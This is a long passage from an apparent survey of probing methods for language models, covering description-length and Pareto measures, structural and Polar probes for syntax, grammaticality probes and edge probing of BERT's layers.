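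The comparison was repeated with ten MLP probes of different sizes. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags than on the real tags in eight of the ten settings, but the random tags always took more bits to encode. For real tags, the online code length at layer 1 stayed between 87,000 and 96,000 bits and was always shorter than at layer 2. The ranking of those two layers by accuracy changed with the random seed.

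This stability was shown only across ten MLP probes, so a linear probe might not give the same answer. Even among those ten, the codelength for the random tags ranged from 477,000 to 790,000 bits at layer 1. The two codes can also rank layers differently. In a test of whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the online code was shorter for ELMo's trained second layer than for a random one (55,000 bits against 65,000), while the variational code was slightly shorter for the random layer (54,300 against 56,800).

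The clearest benefit is in comparisons with untrained networks. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, a probe on ELMo's first layer was 97.8 percent accurate, against 95.7 percent when the layers above the word vectors had random weights. The online code was 192,000 bits long for the trained network and 294,000 for the random one. Zhang and Bowman had to shrink the training set by hand to find a similar gap, whereas the online code includes small training sets automatically.

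### Accuracy against complexity

Description length combines a probe's errors and its complexity into one number. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) measure the two separately. They train many probes on the same activations, plot accuracy against complexity, and keep each probe unless another is both simpler and more accurate. The area under the resulting curve, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises how accurate the probes are across levels of complexity.

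The complexity of a linear probe can be measured by the rank of its weight matrix $W$ or by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For an MLP, complexity can be measured by shuffling the labels across tokens, training the same probe again and recording how many of the shuffled training labels it can memorise.

*Pareto Probing* found that, surprisingly, fastText and simple one-vector-per-word encodings beat BERT on part-of-speech labels in Basque, Finnish and Turkish at every level of probe complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. The paper's explanation is that simple probes can use little besides a word's identity, which is nearly enough for this task. Looking up each word's label in a dictionary gets 86 percent of English tags right. The one-vector-per-word encodings had a further advantage, since training adjusted their vectors along with the probe and the nuclear norm of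 $W$ doesn't count those vectors. That can't explain fastText's success, because its vectors stayed fixed.

The proposed solution was a harder task. If a task barely needs context, no way of scoring the probe will reveal much about how a model handles context. When the probe had to recover the whole dependency tree of an English sentence, the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27), which had by far the least training data in the earlier experiments.

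### What the researcher still has to choose

| Measure | What it estimates | What the researcher chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | bits in the activation, whatever the effort | how hard to search for a good probe; the control function |
| Usable information | bits available to a given family of predictors | the family |
| Conditional probing | usable bits beyond a baseline | the family; the baseline |
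| Online code | bits to send the labels while learning | probe, training procedure, block sizes |
| Variational code | bits to send the probe and the labels | probe, prior over weights |
| Pareto probing | accuracy at each level of complexity | probes, measure and range of complexity |

All of these measures still require choosing a probe family. Usable information makes this choice explicit. In the variational code, much of the choice is made through the prior, and *Pareto Probing* points out that one can always rig a prior to favour certain probes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes more generally that the same model can have a short description under one code and a very long one under another.

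The online code's length depends on the learning algorithm, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes, even though no weights are transmitted. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the extra bits are an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights, which supports treating them as the bits needed to describe the model. But that description length is relative to the weights the training algorithm tends to produce, so a different optimiser gives a different measure. The online code is still useful, since Voita and Titov's layer rankings barely depended on the size of the MLP, but its result is not independent of the probe.

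### Theories of which probes to allow

The usual argument for simple probes is that they can't compute the property themselves. *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares probing to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can too, but a clever stranger's success doesn't show that the adult could follow them. By this reasoning, a probe should be less complex than the model it probes.

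*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) bounds what a probe can achieve on its own. If its weights can store $P$ bits, it can't reproduce more than $P$ bits about $N$ random yes-or-no labels. With one bit of storage for every ten labels, it could fit at most about 68 percent of them, and this figure approaches 50 percent as $N$ grows with $P$ fixed. Control tasks avoid this limit because each word always gets the same label, so the amount to memorise grows with the vocabulary rather than the number of tokens.

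Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to derive the right probe family from first principles. If two models give identical outputs for every input, then under standard assumptions the vectors entering their final prediction step can differ only by an invertible linear map plus a shift. The choice between such coordinate systems is arbitrary, so a probe family shouldn't make a property look accessible in one and inaccessible in another. Lee and Kondor also require the probes to form a finite-dimensional linear space, which keeps them shallow. They prove that the only nonzero families of scoring functions that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree.

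A linear probe is a polynomial probe of degree 1. Degree 2 adds products of coordinates, which matter for some very simple properties. Lee and Kondor embedded two random signs in 64 dimensions and tested whether probes could detect if the signs were equal. A linear probe was at chance (50.1 percent), while a quadratic one was always right. However, a full quadratic score on 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million coefficients, compared with 4,097 for a linear score.

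They also tested whether a subject and a verb agree in number, using scores from 30 linear probes on each word. On Pythia-410m, a linear combination of the scores reached an AUROC of 0.755, and a restricted quadratic one reached 0.955. Every pair joined a subject and a verb from different sentences, so the model had never processed the two together. The experiment therefore shows that number can be decoded at each word and that comparing number between two words requires multiplying their scores, but not that the model represents agreement.

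The theorem doesn't cover every probe that is unaffected by changes of coordinates. MLP probes of a fixed size are also unaffected, because their first layer can absorb the change. They fall outside the theorem only because adding two of them gives a larger MLP, so they don't form a linear space. The symmetry is exact only at the final layer, and Lee and Kondor leave open what replaces it in the middle layers, where researchers do much of their probing. Their principle is perhaps most useful as a warning about penalties. For instance, rescaling the activations changes the nuclear norm a probe needs but not its rank.

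Othello-GPT, a model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, shows why the choice of degree matters. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-examined published probes of it. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty was 74 percent accurate, worse than the 80 percent achievable by knowing who placed each disc and ignoring later flips. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move, a linear probe reached 99 percent. A disc's colour depends on combining "mine or theirs" with whose turn it is, much like comparing two signs. The first probe therefore did poorly because of how the researchers had framed the labels, not because the model lacked information about the board.

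A linear probe can succeed even when the network has not learned a linear representation of the property. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two hidden variables through a fixed random transformation and then through a small network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly, even if the network's weights were random. They suggest also predicting the activations from the variables. At a width of 1,024, the variables explained 99 percent of the variance in the activations of a network trained with weight decay, but only about 20 percent in the random one. Their experiments with real models used images. A low percentage would be less informative in a language model, because its activations encode many things besides any one property, such as part of speech.

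Garg returns to the data processing inequality and uses it to set a scale. The best possible prediction from the full input is a ceiling on any probe's score, and the best prediction from some simple part of the input is a floor. The quantity to report is how far the probe gets from one to the other:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

In an artificial task where Garg could compute both the floor and the ceiling, a change in the data lowered a probe's $R^2$ from 0.64 to 0.40, which on its own would suggest a worse representation. The same change lowered the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.47 and raised the floor from 0.01 to 0.09, so $U$ rose from 0.78 to 0.82. For most properties of natural text, nobody knows the ceiling, so Garg set it to 1 when rescoring published language-model probes, which can only make $U$ too low. The researcher also has to decide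 which simple features count towards the floor.

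## What probes found about syntax

Most of the examples so far have used part-of-speech tags, most of which can be predicted from a table of each word's usual tag. Syntactic links between words are a harder test, because the same word links to different words in different sentences. Much of the work on these links uses the structural probe, and researchers have since tried to establish what that probe relies on.

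### From trees to distances

In a dependency tree, every word except the root depends on another word, its head. The root is usually the main verb. In "The cat chased mice", "The" depends on "cat", and both "cat" and "mice" depend on the root, "chased". A full tree also labels each link, for example "subject" for the link between "cat" and "chased".

It isn't obvious how a list of numbers, such as an activation, could contain a discrete object like a tree. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, started from the fact that both have distances. The distance between two words in a tree, $d_T$, is the number of links on the path between them, so "The" and "mice" are three apart. Two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1, so the distances determine the tree, apart from the directions of its links.

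Activations encode many things besides syntax, so the raw distance between two of them is unlikely to match the tree. The probe therefore learns a matrix $B$ that picks out the relevant part of the space, and measures squared distance there:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

Training looks for the $B$ that brings these values closest to the tree distances over all pairs of words in all training sentences $s$, where $|s|$ is the number of words in the sentence:

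$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| \, d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \, \right|$$

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice, and some geometry suggests why. If each link in the tree has its own perpendicular direction, and crossing a link means moving one unit in that direction, the words of "The cat chased mice" can be placed at (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). By Pythagoras, the squared distance from "The" to "mice" is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the number of links between them. The same construction works for any tree. Unsquared distances can't match every tree, because a verb with three dependents would have to be the midpoint between every two of them, which is impossible for three different points.

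A trained probe only approximates the tree. Suppose it gives these distances (the numbers are invented):

| Pair | Tree distance | Probe's squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| The – cat | 1 | 0.9 |
| cat – mice | 2 | 1.2 |
| cat – chased | 1 | 1.4 |
| chased – mice | 1 | 1.6 |
| The – chased | 2 | 2.1 |
| The – mice | 3 | 2.6 |

The researcher turns the distances into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to add the shortest links first and skip any that would close a loop. Here that gives The–cat, cat–mice and cat–chased. The cat–mice link is wrong because "mice" should attach to "chased". The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of correct links that the probe finds, which here is 2/3.

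That is less impressive than it sounds, because four words can form only 16 different trees, and a tree picked at random would get half of the links right on average. Linking each word to the next would have got all three links right. Random guessing does much worse on longer sentences, but linking neighbours remains a strong baseline.

Distances don't show which of two linked words is the head. To identify it, Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to make the squared length $\lVert Bh_i \rVert^2$ match the word's depth, the number of links between the word and the root. The deeper word in each linked pair is the dependent.

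### The original results

Hewitt and Manning tested ELMo and BERT on Wall Street Journal text from the Penn Treebank.

| Source of the tree | Links found (UUAS) | Root found |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's context-free word vectors | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| Weighted average of nearby word vectors | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| Word vectors passed through an untrained LSTM | 59.8% | 64.4% |
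| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

About half of all links in this text join neighbouring words, so linking each word to the next gives a baseline score of around 50 percent. The untrained LSTM scores 60 percent, mostly through simple departures from this chain. BERT-large scores more than 22 points above the LSTM. This gap is hard to attribute to the probe, which had the same capacity each time it was used.

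The matrix $B$ could also be small. Projecting onto more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gain in any of the three models, although their activations have 768 or 1,024 dimensions.

Hewitt and Manning acknowledged that a deep network would almost certainly find more links than their probe. They wanted to test the strict claim that one linear transformation gives every pair of words in every sentence roughly the right distance. The probe's score of 82.5 percent supports that claim as an approximation, but it doesn't measure how much syntax BERT has learned.

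These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and later scores are not always higher. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports peak scores of 56 to 67 percent for 13 structural probes. Its sentences came from a treebank of web text with a different annotation scheme, so the lower scores don't mean the models had learned less grammar.

### Adding the type and direction of each link

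"The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat" have dependency trees of the same shape, so a structural probe cannot tell who chased whom. The Polar Probe, which Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, introduced, keeps the idea that linked words lie close together and adds a requirement about angles. For each link $e$ it takes the difference between the two words' activations, $\delta_e = h_i - h_j$. After multiplication by $B$, links of the same type should point in the same direction, and links of different types should be perpendicular:

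$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_S + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e,e'} \big(\cos(B\delta_e, B\delta_{e'}) - \mathbb{1}[\text{same type}]\big)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_S$ is the structural probe's loss, $N$ is the number of pairs of links, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for two links of the same type and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ was 10.

After training, the average of all links of a given type, such as subject links, serves as the prototype for that type. A new link gets the type whose prototype is most nearly parallel to it. If the link points the opposite way from that prototype, the head and the dependent swap places.

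On the web treebank, the Polar Probe aligned links of the same type much better than links of different types, with an AUROC of 0.95. The structural probe reached 0.74, below the 0.80 for raw activations with no probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues think raw activations probably reached 0.80 because words of the same class cluster together. A link between a determiner and a noun is then easy to recognise from the two words' classes. Subject and object links both join a noun to a verb, so word classes are not enough to tell them apart, but the Polar Probe gives them different directions.

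A Polar Probe on a randomly initialised model stayed at chance (0.50). This baseline is easier to beat than Hewitt and Manning's untrained LSTM, which received trained word vectors as input.

A stricter score counts a link only if its two words, its type and its direction are all correct. By that measure, Diego-Simón and colleagues found 70.2 percent of links in BERT-large, 62.9 percent in Llama-2-7B and 60.6 percent in Mistral-7B. BERT may lead the two much larger models partly because its attention runs in both directions. In the other two, a word's activation can't reflect later words, so any sign that "cat" is the subject of "chased" has to be in the activation for "chased".

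### Nonsense words

A probe could link "chased" to "mice" without using grammar, simply because cats chase mice. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, argued that earlier work had never ruled this out. They replaced regular nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in a treebank's test sentences with invented words in the same grammatical form, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The correct trees stay the same, so a probe that relies on syntax alone should do equally well on both versions.

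"Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?" tests two probes on nonsense sentences after training them on BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa representations of ordinary sentences. The structural probe learns a matrix that predicts the distances between words in the syntax tree, while the perceptron probe learns the same kind of matrix but is trained to produce the correct spanning tree. Both probes did worse on the nonsense sentences in all three models.

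With the perceptron probe, the share of links found fell by 15.4 percentage points on average, but BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that used only each word and its position. The results were worse with the structural probe, which was scored by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. Its baseline was the most common tree for each sentence length, regardless of the words. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

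So the probes do use meaning, or at least familiarity with the words. It is less clear how much syntax they can recover without these cues, because they were trained only on real words. The directions in $B$ that work best for real words may not work best for invented words, even if the model has parsed the sentence correctly. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell made this point too. They wanted to train on nonsense sentences as well but did not have enough invented words, and they declined to draw any conclusion about what BERT knows.

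They also objected that a structural probe has to predict very little. A five-word sentence such as "The old man the boats" has only 125 possible trees without labels or directions, and some shapes are much more common than others. With directions and 36 types of link, there are over a billion. This is a good reason to score probes on labelled trees, which the Polar Probe later made possible.

### Distance, depth and nearby nouns

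Average scores don't show which links a probe gets wrong, so *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) scores each of 42 grammatical relations separately. Diego-Simón and colleagues (2025) studied Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, and broke the scores down by how many words separate the two linked words, how deep the link is in the tree, and how predictable the words are.

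On natural text, the probes were less accurate when linked words were farther apart or the link was deeper in the syntax tree. For links ten levels down, they did no better than raw activations. The predictability of the words made little difference. Because these three factors are correlated in real sentences, Diego-Simón and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from all three whether the probe would find a link. Distance and depth again mattered most.

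The 80,000 template sentences separate the factors more cleanly. In each, the question is whether the probe links a verb to its subject.

| Structure | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Added adverbs | The mouse quickly and silently moves | accuracy had dropped by about 40 points at a distance of three words |
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | the probe often linked the verb to the nearest noun |
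| Centre embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | inner pairs, which are closer together, did better than outer ones |
| Right branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | accuracy fell with depth, then partly recovered at the end |

The adverbs are the most telling case because they add no competing noun, and no reader would have trouble with the sentence. In centre-embedded sentences, an inner subject and verb are deeper in the tree but closer together, and closeness has the larger effect. When the subject and verb were adjacent in these sentences, raw activations did as well as either probe.

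The probe produced mostly wrong trees even when a sentence had only one prepositional phrase. In a sentence like "The keys to the cabinet are big", it tended to link the verb to both nouns. It made more errors when the nearby noun matched the subject in number, and still more when the verb had the wrong form. People also make agreement errors when another noun comes between subject and verb, but they don't usually misread a sentence this simple.

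*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a companion essay to Hewitt and Manning's paper, had been more optimistic about such cases. It shows four sentences in which the subject and verb stay close together in BERT-large as more nouns come between them, but these were only illustrations, and the essay left a thorough study to later work. The large test deserves more weight, although the failures it found were milder in BERT-large than in the two GPT-type models.

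Probes may lose accuracy on links between distant words because most links in their training data join adjacent words, which biases them toward short links. The Polar Probe's accuracy fell more slowly with distance than the structural probe's, even though both used the same activations, so at least some of the structural probe's loss comes from the probe itself. Diego-Simón and colleagues also note that the models may encode syntax nonlinearly or may sometimes get the structure wrong.

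They take the small effect of predictability as a sign that probes should work well on nonsensical sentences. The nonsense-word results seem to conflict with this prediction, but they are compatible with the small effect of predictability, because an unexpected real word still has a familiar meaning and part of speech, while an invented word has neither. The probes seem to cope with unexpected words but not with invented ones.

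On ordinary text, the probes still found links far more accurately than raw activations or a word-distance baseline did. They detect some syntactic information, but are least reliable on long, deeply nested sentences, where syntax matters most.

### How trees form across layers

*Derivational Probing* (2025) asks whether a model builds small phrases first or starts with the main clause. It divides each tree into links within phrases, such as the one between "The" and "cat", and links between the main verb and its direct dependents. For each layer $\ell$, it trains a structural probe on a weighted average of all activations up to that layer and records the score $S(\ell)$ for each group of links. The expected layer is the average of the layer numbers, weighted by how much each layer improves the score:

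$$E = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell \, \big(S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)\big)}{\sum_{\ell} \big(S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)\big)}$$

If the score rises from 50 percent to 60 percent at layer 1 and 80 percent at layer 2, then stops rising, the expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 20) / 30, or about 1.7.

The study used 50,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences, with syntax trees from an automatic parser. In BERT-base and BERT-large, links within phrases had a lower expected layer than links to the main verb for all four sentence patterns. This is consistent with the models assembling phrases first and then joining them. But links within phrases are also shorter, and structural probes find short links more easily. Link length is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because in GPT-2 the two kinds of link appeared at about the same depth.

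The paper also connects this timing to errors. The models had to prefer sentences like "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" to the same sentence with "avoids". BERT-base was right on 984 of 1,000 pairs and BERT-large on 983. In BERT-base's failures, the main-clause links had formed earlier than usual, while in BERT-large's they had formed later. The paper suggests that there is a best time to connect the main clause, and that either model can miss it. This is a hypothesis at most, because it rests on 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the two sets point in opposite directions.

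### A probe for grammaticality

Besides a sentence's tree structure, a model could also represent whether the sentence is grammatical. Researchers often test this by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one small respect, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". This works less well for unrelated sentences. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make that mistake, so a model may well assign it a higher probability than a long, unusual sentence that is grammatical.

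Wang and colleagues tested whether activations contain a better signal than string probability, measured here as the average log-probability per token. They trained their linear probe only on ordinary and damaged sentences, then applied it to three English benchmarks. The table shows approximate ranges across six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

| Benchmark and measure | String probability | Probe |
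|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, accuracy within minimal pairs | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, AUROC over all sentences | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, AUROC | 0.64–0.69 | 0.75–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, AUROC | 0.52–0.54 | 0.58–0.69 |

The first two rows use the same sentences. String probability does reasonably well at comparing a sentence with its counterpart, but it is not far above chance at ranking all the good sentences against all the bad ones. The probe's performance drops less between the two tasks. The probe also did better than giving the models a few examples in the prompt and asking whether each sentence was acceptable.

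Surprisingly, a probe trained on crudely damaged sentences could also detect some subtle errors. On subject–verb agreement, it chose the right sentence in 88 to 97 percent of pairs. Probes trained on BLiMP transferred even more easily in the other direction, detecting the damaged sentences with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the probe was simply a better estimate of how likely a sentence is. They used pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", where both sentences are grammatical but one is less plausible. String probability did better than the probe on these pairs. On the grammar benchmarks, the two scores were weakly to moderately correlated (0.09 to 0.47), and adding string probability to the probe's input did not consistently improve its results.

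A separate regression predicted string probability from the same activations fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.51 and 0.73. The activations therefore contain information about both grammaticality and string probability, and the grammaticality probe mostly uses a different part of them than the regression does. The probe is weak on plausibility partly because its training did not require it to distinguish an award from a battle. This doesn't undermine the main result that the activations contain a signal for well-formedness that string probability captures poorly.

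String probability, however, was more accurate than the probe in all six models on two of BLiMP's twelve categories. One was ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can fill in. The other was agreement between a pronoun such as "themselves" and the noun it refers to, where string probability was already 98 or 99 percent accurate. Even there, the probe had a higher AUROC across unpaired sentences, so its advantage is clearest when sentences are not compared in pairs.

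Wang and colleagues also tested the English-trained probe on Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, using four models. Its AUROC matched or exceeded that of string probability in every case. The best result was for Swedish in Gemma-2-9B, where the probe scored 0.83 and string probability scored 0.66. Many of the probe's other scores were between 0.57 and 0.65. For Russian, string probability did worse than chance, which made the probe look better by comparison. On Dutch minimal pairs, string probability was more accurate than the probe in all four models, by 2 to 9 points.

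Probes trained on the other six languages transferred less well. In Llama-3.2-1B, the only model in this test, their AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.60, compared with 0.57 to 0.68 for the English probe. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained mostly on English represent other languages in English-like terms. But the English probe was trained on damaged sentences and the others on benchmarks of human judgments, so the difference may come from the probes' training data instead of the language. Training probes on Swedish or Chinese sentences damaged in the same way would test this.

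### How concentrated the information is

Structural probes need only about 64 dimensions, so grammar might occupy a few identifiable places in a model. Wang and colleagues joined the activations from all layers into one long vector and trained probes on it with a penalty that forces most of the weights to zero. A probe needed only about ten coordinates to work well on BLiMP, but random sets of the same size also performed above chance. The signal is spread widely, though some coordinates carry much more of it than others.

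*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar answer for parts of speech. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a very long list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers hope that each number, or latent, corresponds to a single understandable feature, in which case there might be one latent for nouns and another for verbs.

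In layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, Bondielli and colleagues found that each part-of-speech tag needed a group of latents rather than a single one, and that the groups overlapped. For example, the latents selected for adjectives were often active on nouns too. The information is still fairly compact, since a probe on 498 latents predicted the 17 tags with close to 88 percent accuracy, about the same as a probe on all 130,246 latents that were active in the treebank. Determiners and other classes with few members needed smaller groups than nouns or verbs. Bondielli and colleagues caution that this may only reflect the number of different words in each class, since a handful of latents for particular words could cover all the determiners.

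In their baselines, a probe on the model's starting vectors also scored 88 percent, so little of this accuracy depends on context. A probe on the ordinary activations of layer 30 scored 92 percent. On a control task, the probe on the latents scored only 54 percent, so it was not simply memorising words.

### The literature as a whole

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers, published up to July 2025, that tested language models for syntax. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85 percent reported recovering syntactic information. The rest had mixed results or failed to recover it.

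That percentage counts the papers that reported success, regardless of how much syntax each one found. A probe that finds 60 percent of links and one that finds 80 percent can both count as a success, even though linking neighbouring words finds about half. Papers with positive results are also easier to publish, as Graichen and colleagues point out. The figure is good evidence that some syntactic information is widely decodable, but we can't infer much from it about the amount.

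The evidence also comes mostly from English and from BERT and its variants. Of all 337 papers, 69 percent tested only English and 91 percent included it. BERT accounts for 30 percent of the individual results, and BERT with its variants for 58 percent. Only 13 percent of the studies compared bidirectional models with GPT-type ones, although studies using structural probes, the Polar Probe and *Derivational Probing* all found differences between the two.

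Graichen and colleagues found that in tests of models' outputs, accuracy varied a good deal with the grammatical phenomenon. On BLiMP, median accuracy was above 85 percent for every kind of agreement but below 75 percent for quantifiers and for rules about which noun a pronoun can refer to. Probing studies, however, reported success at similar rates for all phenomena, so a successful probe is weak evidence that a model will handle the same piece of grammar well in practice.

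## What probes found about word forms and meaning, and in which layers

A structural probe can only find trees, so it can't compare syntax with meaning. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced a probing method that handles both. It is called edge probing because it turns every task into labelling an edge, which is a link between two stretches of text. A follow-up by three members of the team made one of the best-known claims in the probing literature, that BERT handles syntax in earlier layers and meaning in later ones.

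### One classifier for many tasks

An edge probe can test whether a model's activations for "The cat chased mice" reveal who did the chasing. It receives the activations for two spans, "chased" and "The cat", and predicts the cat's role in the chasing, which here is the agent. For part-of-speech tagging, the probe receives a single word. For named entities, it receives a name such as "Disney" and classifies it as a person, place, organisation and so on. For coreference, it receives two expressions, such as "Disney" and "it", and predicts whether they refer to the same thing.

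The classifier always has the same design. It passes each activation in a span through a linear projection, then averages the span's tokens into one vector with a small attention layer. It joins the vectors of the two spans and feeds them to a two-layer MLP, which outputs a separate probability for each label. The score is F1, pooled over all labels. The researcher supplies the correct spans, so the task is easier than full parsing or role labelling, where a system also has to find them.

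The probe gets activations only from inside the spans, so any information it has about the rest of the sentence, such as whether "the cat" comes before or after "chased", must come from the model.

*A Matter of Framing* simplifies this design by replacing the MLP with a single projection, to make the probe more selective. It also learns separate layer weights for the two words in a pair, because a probe may need different information from a verb than from its subject.

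### Which tasks gained from context

Tenney and colleagues probed four models and compared each with a probe on that model's own context-free vectors. The table gives F1 scores for ELMo and the gains for ELMo and BERT-large, in points. (Rounding explains differences of 0.1.)

| Task | ELMo, context-free | ELMo, full | ELMo gain | BERT-large gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
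| Phrase type | 69.1 | 84.6 | 15.4 | 18.0 |
| Dependency label | 80.4 | 93.9 | 13.6 | 15.2 |
| Named entities | 92.0 | 95.6 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Core semantic roles | 73.6 | 92.6 | 19.0 | 18.3 |
| Other semantic roles | 75.4 | 84.1 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| Coreference | 75.3 | 84.0 | 8.7 | 15.7 |
| Proto-roles | 80.1 | 84.8 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Pronoun puzzles | 54.3 | 53.5 | −0.8 | 8.4 |
| Relations between nouns | 55.7 | 77.8 | 22.1 | 26.2 |

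Core roles include the agent and the thing acted on, and the other roles include purpose and cause. Proto-roles are finer properties, such as whether the agent was aware of what it was doing. The pronoun puzzles use sentences like "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", where grammar alone isn't enough to tell who "they" refers to.

Tenney and colleagues concluded that context helps mainly with syntax. It improved probe results a lot for phrase types and dependency labels, but only a little for proto-roles and pronoun puzzles. Among semantic roles, core roles gained twice as much as non-core roles, but core roles follow syntax closely, since the agent is usually the subject.

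The largest gain was on a semantic task, classifying relations such as cause and effect between two nouns. Much of that gain seems to come from keywords such as "caused". When Tenney and colleagues gave the context-free probe an unordered list of the sentence's words, it recovered more than 70 percent of the improvement from ELMo.

Their conclusion fits ELMo better than BERT-large, where coreference gained slightly more than dependency labels. BERT-large also improved on the pronoun puzzles, but that figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of about six points either way and scores from separate runs ranging from the mid-50s to the high 60s. Gains in points also understate progress on easy tasks. For example, ELMo's 6.3-point gain on part-of-speech tagging removed two thirds of the errors.

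Another experiment suggests that syntax did well because syntactic labels depend mostly on nearby words. Tenney and colleagues let the context-free probe also see neighbouring words. Adding one word on each side closed 72 percent of the gap to ELMo, averaged over the tasks, and adding two on each side closed 79 percent. With two words on each side, the probe matched ELMo on phrase types but stayed further behind on coreference, proto-roles and non-core semantic roles.

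### Two ways to locate a task in BERT

In the classical pipeline for language software, one program tags parts of speech, the next parses the sentence, and others find names, label semantic roles and resolve coreference. Each program can use the results of earlier steps. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tested whether these kinds of information appear in BERT's layers in the same order.

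They measured depth in two ways. For the centre of gravity, the edge probe receives a weighted sum of all the layers' activations:

$$h = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell \, h_\ell, \qquad \text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s_\ell$$

The weights $s_\ell$ are positive and add up to 1, and $\gamma$ sets the overall scale. Training adjusts both along with the rest of the probe. A high centre of gravity means the probe relies mostly on late layers.

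The expected layer is an average of the layer numbers, with each layer weighted by how much it raises the score. The scores come from a series of edge probes, where the first uses only layer 0 and each later probe adds one more layer. *Derivational Probing* later used the same average for syntax trees.

These measures can put two tasks in opposite orders. Here is an invented model with four layers above the starting vectors:

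| Layer | Task A: F1 up to this layer | Task A: weight | Task B: F1 up to this layer | Task B: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0.05 | 70 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 86 | 0.10 | 76 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 88 | 0.15 | 86 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 89 | 0.30 | 90 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 90 | 0.40 | 90 | 0.05 |

Task A gains 16, 2, 1 and 1 points from the four layers, so its expected layer is (1 × 16 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 1) / 20 = 1.35. Task B's is 1.90, so A comes before B by this measure. But A's centre of gravity is 2.90 and B's is 2.10, which puts A after B. Most examples of task A are easy and need only one layer of context, which keeps its expected layer low. A few hard examples need the top layers. Those layers also contain what the easy examples need, so a probe with access to all the layers gives the top ones most of the weight.

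The pattern was similar in BERT-large, which has 24 layers. For many tasks, the biggest gains came from layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to examples that a probe can guess from shallow cues.

Both measures still put five tasks in the same order, with part-of-speech tags first, then phrase types, dependency labels, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer BERT-base showed the same general order. Named entities fit it less neatly, because layer 1 was enough for many of them, while predictions for others kept improving up to the high layers.

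For proto-roles and relations between nouns, the weights were close to uniform. Uniform weights over layers 0 to 24 give a centre of gravity of 12 for any task, so a value near 12 here reflects the even weighting and doesn't show that the middle layers matter most for these tasks.

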